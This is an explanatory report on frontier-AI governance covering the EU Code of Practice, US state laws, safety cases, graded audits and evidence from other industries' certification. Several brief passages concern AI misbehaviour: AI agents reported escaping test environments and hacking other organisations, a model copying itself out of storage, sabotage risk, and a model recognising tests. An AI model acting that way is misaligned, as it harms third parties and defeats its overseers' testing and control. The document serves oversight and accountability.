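The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks specific to such models. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance. The page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

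The safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, bases all its other requirements on a framework. In it, the developer defines measurable tiers for each main risk, including at least one its model has not yet reached, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The developer gives the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. At least once a year, it assesses whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and records every departure and the reasons for it. The chapter does not clearly require the developer to send this assessment to the AI Office, but the office can ask for records of key decisions.

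Before releasing a model, the developer also writes a **model report**. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For instance, a developer might consider its model too weak at hacking to be dangerous, but name new software tools that would make the model better at it. If such tools appear, the developer has to update the report. This rule is useful because the developer must commit in advance to what would change its assessment.

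The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show how a test worked, but they are too few to show how often it went wrong. If the developer had scored 10% of the answers incorrectly, five random samples would include none of the errors 59% of the time.

**Outside evaluators** must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search. They must be financially independent of the developer and should get the access, information and time they need. Under the chapter, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. After release, the developer must also give some independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It must not take legal action over the findings of evaluators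 who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of those findings by no more than 30 business days.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents resemble those for high-risk systems, but the Code adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies itself out of secure storage. The first report can leave out the cause. The developer then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

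The Code also divides **responsibility for risk** among four roles:

| Role | Who might hold it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board | Supervises how the company manages risk |
| Ownership | The head of research or product | Manages the risks of the models and the response to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer who does not also run research or products | Helps with risk assessments and checks them |
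| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Tells the board whether the arrangements work |

The European Commission's report on how to interpret these rules, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), finds that the division of roles needs the most clarification and offers a checklist. An organisation chart is easy to check, but an assessor would learn more by asking how often the risk officer has objected to a release and what happened next.

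CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. That seems right for the reports and outside tests. The Code is weaker on the level of acceptable risk. Developers still set that level themselves, although they must justify it and allow a safety margin.

### What the Commission can now do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

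Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the computers that run it, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are testing. It may appoint independent experts, but must consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Developers have at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

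These powers let the Commission do much more than read a framework. It could check all four items in the biological-attack example, but it needs enough skilled staff to do so. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The scope of the powers is also uncertain. The Act exempts research, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers tests inside a company.

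### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California makes a large developer's own framework legally binding. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

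New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The bill they originally passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations, but the amended law relies on disclosure instead.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
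|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Publication | A framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same |
| Truthfulness | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | A similar ban |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
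| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's ban on false statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exemption would probably protect a developer that honestly underestimated a risk, but not one that claimed to have tested every model when its records showed two untested releases. The ban therefore works best where records exist, and whistleblowers may be the only people who know of them.

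SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send summaries of the risks from this internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The public does not see these summaries, and developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the Attorney General enforces the penalties. However, the law gives no one the kind of access to models that the Commission has.

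For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million (0.01% of revenue), while the EU's limit would be $300 million. A lawsuit and the bad publicity may matter more than the fine. A binding framework also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague promise is harder to break. SB 53 only partly addresses this, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days but may still weaken its rules.

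In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, so published frameworks were not enough to prevent such incidents. By early December, the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies to its questions, according to Stanciuc. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California had by then sued OpenAI over its safeguards and its public statements about them.

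### Safety cases

A developer can fully follow its framework and still release a dangerous model if the framework overlooks a risk. A safety case addresses this by starting with a **claim** about the system's safety. The developer then gives an **argument** for the claim and supports each step with **evidence**. A **defeater** is a reason to doubt the claim, the argument or the evidence. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

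The provider of the ranking software could build a short case for this claim: "When employers use version 5 as instructed to rank applicants for office jobs, it leaves at most 10% of qualified applicants out of the top group." The argument is that the software will do about as well in use as it did in a test, for the following reasons:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
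| The software did well enough in the test | It missed 80 of 1,000 qualified applicants (8%), which gives an upper 95% bound of about 9.6% | The 1,000 come from only 50 hiring rounds, so their results may not be independent |
| The test applicants resemble real ones | The shares of scans and two-column CVs match those in 20 employers' files | A new customer receives mostly phone photographs of CVs |
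| The provider knows who was qualified | Two recruiters read every file and agreed on 95% | Both recruiters undervalue people who have changed careers |
| Employers use the version that the provider tested | Release records name the software version and the language model | The supplier has changed the model without notice |

The first defeater alone could invalidate the claim. If results within a round have a correlation of just 0.05, the 1,000 applicants are equivalent to about 513 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to just over 10%. The provider can then test more rounds or claim 12% instead.

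The third is harder to find because the evidence looks good. Suppose the recruiters overlooked another 100 qualified applicants, all career changers, and the software missed 60 of them. The software then missed 140 of the 1,100 qualified applicants, or 12.7%. The recruiters' 95% agreement did not reveal the problem because they had the same prejudice. A third recruiter with a different background might notice it.

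The case can also succeed but omit something important. The miss rate could be 8% overall but much higher for applicants with career breaks, so the provider would need a separate claim for them.

### How developers and the UK AI Security Institute use them

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has mainly produced templates and sketches that developers can adapt. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues, several of them at the institute, published a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Developers using it break the danger down into specific attacks, choose test tasks that represent the steps of each attack, and argue that a model that fails these tasks could not help an attacker much. An obvious objection is that someone with better tools or more patience could get better results from the same model.

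Arguments that a model is incapable of causing serious harm become less useful as models improve, so the institute has also worked on safety cases for more capable models. In a 2025 sketch, the institute and outside researchers argue that a developer's monitoring would stop a model from causing serious harm even if the model tried to. Another sketch presents an argument, based on training models through debate, that the model would not try. Both arguments depend on assumptions that researchers have not yet established.

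Google DeepMind's framework calls for a review of a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. Since September 2025, the framework has also called for such reviews for some large-scale internal uses. Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases in 2024, and in 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The report has much of the structure of a safety case, since it states a level of risk and argues for it step by step.

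### The objection about confirmation bias

Safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe and to overlook evidence that it is not. For example, a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire in flight over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the work as paperwork.

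Honest staff can make the same mistake with AI tests. Suppose a team runs five tests, each of which an unsafe model would pass 5% of the time by luck, and reports only the most favourable result. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model has a 23% chance of passing at least one. The team may believe that the other four had technical problems.

Safety engineers have proposed several remedies:

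- **Start from the hazards.** Leveson wants engineers to ask how the system could cause harm, instead of collecting reasons why it will not.
- **Record the defeaters.** Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in a method called Assurance 2.0, have developers search actively for doubts and keep them in the case, along with the answers and any doubts that remain.
- **Write an opposing case.** Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a separate team should argue that the AI system is dangerous, so that decision-makers can compare the two cases.
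- **Fix the tests in advance.** A team that has named its tests and pass marks beforehand can't quietly drop the four it failed.

The opposing case seems the most valuable, provided the team making it has the same access to the model and does not report to the manager who wants to release it. All four remedies also depend on someone being willing to stop the release.

### What outsiders have found

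Several groups have scored companies from public information. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how well 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. A firm that protects its weights but publishes nothing about it also scores zero, so outsiders cannot tell from these scores whether any of the 11 left their weights unprotected.

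SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, rated the frameworks themselves. In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues compared 12 of them with 65 criteria from established risk management, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores don't show whether a company keeps the promises in its framework, so this study measures something different from Wang's. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index combines both kinds of assessment with other topics, and gave no company better than a C+ in December 2025. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but it publishes the evidence behind its grades.

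Reviewers with access to non-public information can find faulty reasoning that a scorecard would miss. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage and agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument and evidence. It reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and warned that the model's ability to recognise tests may have weakened the evidence. However, the company invites these reviewers, and they depend largely on what it shows them.

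### Audits with graded levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check both what developers claim about safety and security and how well they manage it. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with more access than the one before:

| Level | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
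| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions through an interface, including written reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, several months | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
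| AAL-3, several years | Full access to all models and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 but consider AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for now. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

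The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for showing that a developer follows its framework. At AAL-1, auditors might report that they found no dangerous hacking ability in three weeks of testing, but they largely trust the company's account of its procedures. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare release decisions with the written rules, and check that the model on sale is the one they examined. They could therefore establish most of what the biological-attack example requires. They would still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical.

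Higher levels also let auditors examine the whole company. An audit of one released model may reveal nothing about a more dangerous one that staff use internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover internal use, information security and how managers reach decisions.

Companies have good reasons to limit such access, because a leak could expose trade secrets or the model itself. The proposal includes secure rooms, company-controlled devices and strict confidentiality agreements. It would also protect auditors' tests from the company, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. Payment is a harder problem. At the lower levels, the developer could still pay its auditor, subject to disclosure rules and waiting periods for people who move between the two. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay. Several contributors to the proposal work for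 organisations that test AI models and could gain business from it, which is a reason to support its recommendation that a separate body supervise auditors.

Even a thorough audit can go out of date within days, for instance when the developer updates the model or gives it new tools. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If an auditor confirms that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, that result should expire once the developer replaces the filter, even if the certificate is valid for several more months.

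## Evidence on whether certification and audits work

Audits of AI developers are too new to have produced much evidence on whether they work, but other industries have used quality certificates and outside auditors for decades. Researchers have studied how these affected products, workplaces and pollution, and New York City has some early experience with audits of hiring software.

### The selection problem

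Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones is not enough to show that certification works, because the two groups may have differed beforehand. Suppose 100 companies sell software that ranks applicants. Fifty are careful, and their products miss 5% of qualified applicants. The other fifty are careless, and their products miss 15%. If 40 careful and 10 careless companies get a certificate, certified products miss 7% on average and uncertified ones 13%, even though certification has not improved any product.

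An employer choosing between two products can still use such a certificate, because firms that hold one are usually careful. It is much less useful to a lawmaker, because Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system, careful or not, to have a QMS. This requirement improves products only if having a QMS makes firms do better work.

### What happens when firms adopt ISO 9001

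Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, tried to separate the effect of adopting ISO 9001 from existing differences between firms in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Firms with higher sales, bigger payrolls and less dangerous work were more likely to adopt the standard, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similar non-adopter. Adopters went out of business far less often afterwards. Among surviving firms, adopters' sales and employment grew faster, and they paid higher wages. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

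In one of Levine and Toffel's models, the adopters' rate of closure was about 95% below that of the matched firms. It is hard to believe that a quality standard caused such a large difference. An owner who expects to close next year is unlikely to start a certification project, and matching cannot fully correct for plans that the data don't include. However, the two groups had similar payment records and credit ratings, so adopters were not simply in better financial health.

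The injury result is also uncertain because injury costs had risen at the adopters, but not at the matched firms, in the years before adoption. Some of the later improvement may have been a return to normal.

None of these outcomes measures product quality. Most research on product quality relies on surveys of managers, who have reason to think well of a certificate they worked to get. *ISO 9000 Impact on Product Quality in a Defense Procurement Environment* (Blessner, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2012) used inspection results instead. A shipbuilder working for the US Department of Defense had inspected 46,541 deliveries from 791 suppliers. Its inspectors rejected 6.0% of deliveries from suppliers whose quality systems met ISO 9001, and 4.0% from the rest. Excluding paperwork faults, the rates were 2.2% and 1.5%.

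The two groups sold different things, so this does not show that ISO 9001 makes products worse. For part numbers that the shipbuilder bought from both groups, the rejection rate was 4.2% in each. This comparison covered 5,794 deliveries and could have missed a true difference of about one percentage point in either direction, so a modest benefit remains possible. Some suppliers also followed other quality systems, and some that met ISO 9001 did not hold a certificate.

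Evidence on whether certification improves workplace safety is mixed. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 US manufacturers certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety, and found that safety improved after certification, especially in complex operations. In a sample of six Iranian companies, injuries were not clearly lower in years when the companies were certified.

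### Certificates that leave practice unchanged

One explanation for such mixed results is that firms use the same standard in different ways. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate and keep those structures separate from daily work, which later researchers call symbolic adoption. The provider of the ranking software would be adopting a standard symbolically if its procedure required a layout test before each release but staff filled in the whole year's forms in the week before the audit.

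Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor studied ISO 9000-certified firms in China in 2006 and found that firms applied the standard more thoroughly when customers cared about it, monitored the firms and were likely to punish lapses. The surveys that Blessner and colleagues review similarly found that companies that wanted to improve their own work reported more benefits than companies that only wanted the certificate to win contracts.

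*The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (2015) uses FDA inspections to compare certified medical device plants with similar uncertified ones. Plants that obtained a certificate before it was common complied significantly better than their matched group. The advantage was smaller for plants that certified later, plausibly because the early plants wanted better processes, while many later ones followed their customers' demands. Compliance also deteriorated over time after certification. The FDA's inspectors did not depend on the certifier's opinion, so this is better evidence than a survey.

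### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors themselves comes from a randomised experiment, which removes the selection problem. The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions on three visits a year and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose its licence for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

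Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor by lot.
2. **Fixed pay from a common fund.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per factory whatever they reported, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
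3. **Repeat measurements.** Engineers from independent colleges took a random 20% of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Towards the end, the engineers also took repeat measurements at a sample of factories under the old rules. There, auditors had reported only 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat measurements put 59% above it. Auditors were especially fond of values just below the limit, as the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit shows:

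| | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports under the old rules than in the engineers' measurements. The new rules cut this gap by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

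Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in waste water and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. The average reduction depends partly on a few extreme readings under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped these, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

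The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't establish how much each one contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. A reform like this also needs a cooperative regulator. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator in this trial took part from the start and approved the changes.

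### PIP: a certified maker of fraudulent implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under the EU's medical device rules. Its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system and the design of the implants. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been using low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone (Bristows, *Case Analysis*, 2017). Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

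TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times over about a decade and announced its visits, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone beforehand. Its auditors did not test implants or examine purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold.

German and French courts reached different conclusions about TÜV Rheinland's responsibility:

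- **Germany.** Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued the certifier. A court in Frankenthal dismissed a claim against it in 2013, and an appeal court agreed, according to the law firm CMS (2017). Germany's Federal Court of Justice then put questions to the EU's Court of Justice.
- **The EU's Court of Justice.** In February 2017 it ruled that a notified body's role is to protect the people who use the devices, but left it to national law whether they can claim compensation from that body, as Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain. It found no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. A notified body must act, however, when it has evidence that a device may not comply. The German court found no such evidence and rejected Schmitt's claim. In another PIP case in 2020, it accepted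 that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients.
- **France.** A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed this in 2015. France's highest court set that decision aside in 2018, and in 2021 appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found the certifier negligent.

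Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the scandal strongly influenced the revision of EU device law. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. For the riskiest devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities purchased with the number of finished devices. Authorities also vet notified bodies more strictly.

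These rules address almost every method PIP used. The AI Act does not require notified bodies to make surprise visits, and ranking software does not need a notified body at all.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to software like the ranking system since July 2023. Mayuga (2025), who heads the department that enforces the law, told the City Council that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the auditor must be independent, that the employer must publish a summary of the results, and that candidates must receive notice.

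The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool shortlists 6% of men and 4.5% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. It does not require the auditor to check whether the people selected are qualified, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group.

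Early compliance was hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. A missing report does not prove a breach, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that the law does not cover it. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, the law applies only when the tool plays the predominant role in a decision. Employers judge this themselves, so the investigators could not calculate a compliance rate.

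The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

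Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also mention incomplete records at the department. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, these include interviews and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools, which would at least let an official see the software run.

Wright's count and the Comptroller's review both concern whether employers carried out and published audits properly. Neither measures whether the audits made hiring fairer. To find that out, researchers would need selection rates from before and after an employer's first audit, and from similar employers that the law does not cover.

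### Studying ISO/IEC 42001

A study of firms certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would face a severe version of the selection problem. The standard is new, so the firms with the longest record certified early and voluntarily. If they resemble the early medical device plants, they will look better than firms that certify later because a customer requires it.

A useful study would match certified providers with similar uncertified ones and test their products on the same unseen data, before certification and again a year or two later. This would be better evidence about the systems than counting policies or asking managers whether governance has improved, which would reveal little about them. For software that ranks applicants, researchers could compare the share of qualified applicants each product finds and how quickly each provider fixes reported faults. FDA inspections gave researchers an independent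 measure for medical device plants, but there is no comparable public record for AI products.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

The findings on ISO 9001 apply least well to AI systems. If the shipbuilder's data show no clear benefit even in manufacturing, where uniform procedures should help most, a large benefit for trained models seems unlikely. Good records could still help a provider trace and repair faults, a benefit that rejection rates on delivery do not measure.

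The decline in compliance after certification is probably a greater danger for AI than for device plants, because a provider may release many retrained models between yearly audits.

The Gujarat results should carry over better to AI, because they concern the incentives of auditors, who face much the same pressures in any industry. Duflo and colleagues believe the conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits, though they caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. Repeat measurements would also be easier for software than for chimneys, because a laboratory could run 1,000 new CVs through the ranking software without a site visit.

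The difficulty is deciding what to compare the results with. Gujarat's auditors used standard instruments and had legal limits for each pollutant. For ranking software, the laboratory would have to compare its results with the figure the provider declared. If the software fell short, the provider could object that the laboratory's CVs were unusually difficult. The two would therefore need to agree in advance on the kinds of CV in the test and who counts as qualified.

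A software provider could commit a fraud like PIP's by giving auditors a carefully built version of its product and selling employers a cheaper one that runs on a smaller model. Auditors can guard against this by opening an ordinary customer account and checking that the same CVs get the same scores there, allowing for normal variation between runs.

A scheme for ranking software that borrowed from these cases might work like this:

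1. An authority assigns each provider a laboratory by lot and pays it from a fund to which all providers contribute.
2. The laboratory tests the version on sale, through a customer account and without warning, on CVs the provider has never seen.
3. It reports the share of qualified applicants found, with separate figures for scans, two-column layouts and career breaks.
4. A second laboratory repeats one test in five, and the first one's fee depends on how well the results agree.
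5. The authority acts when a result falls well below the declared figure, since Gujarat's factories cleaned up mainly where they had severe penalties to fear.

The fourth step would be the easiest to add to existing audits because the provider could still choose and pay its auditor. But Duflo and colleagues expect repeat checks to be a weak incentive unless auditors are assigned at random, because an auditor who wants to be rehired still gains from a reputation for leniency.
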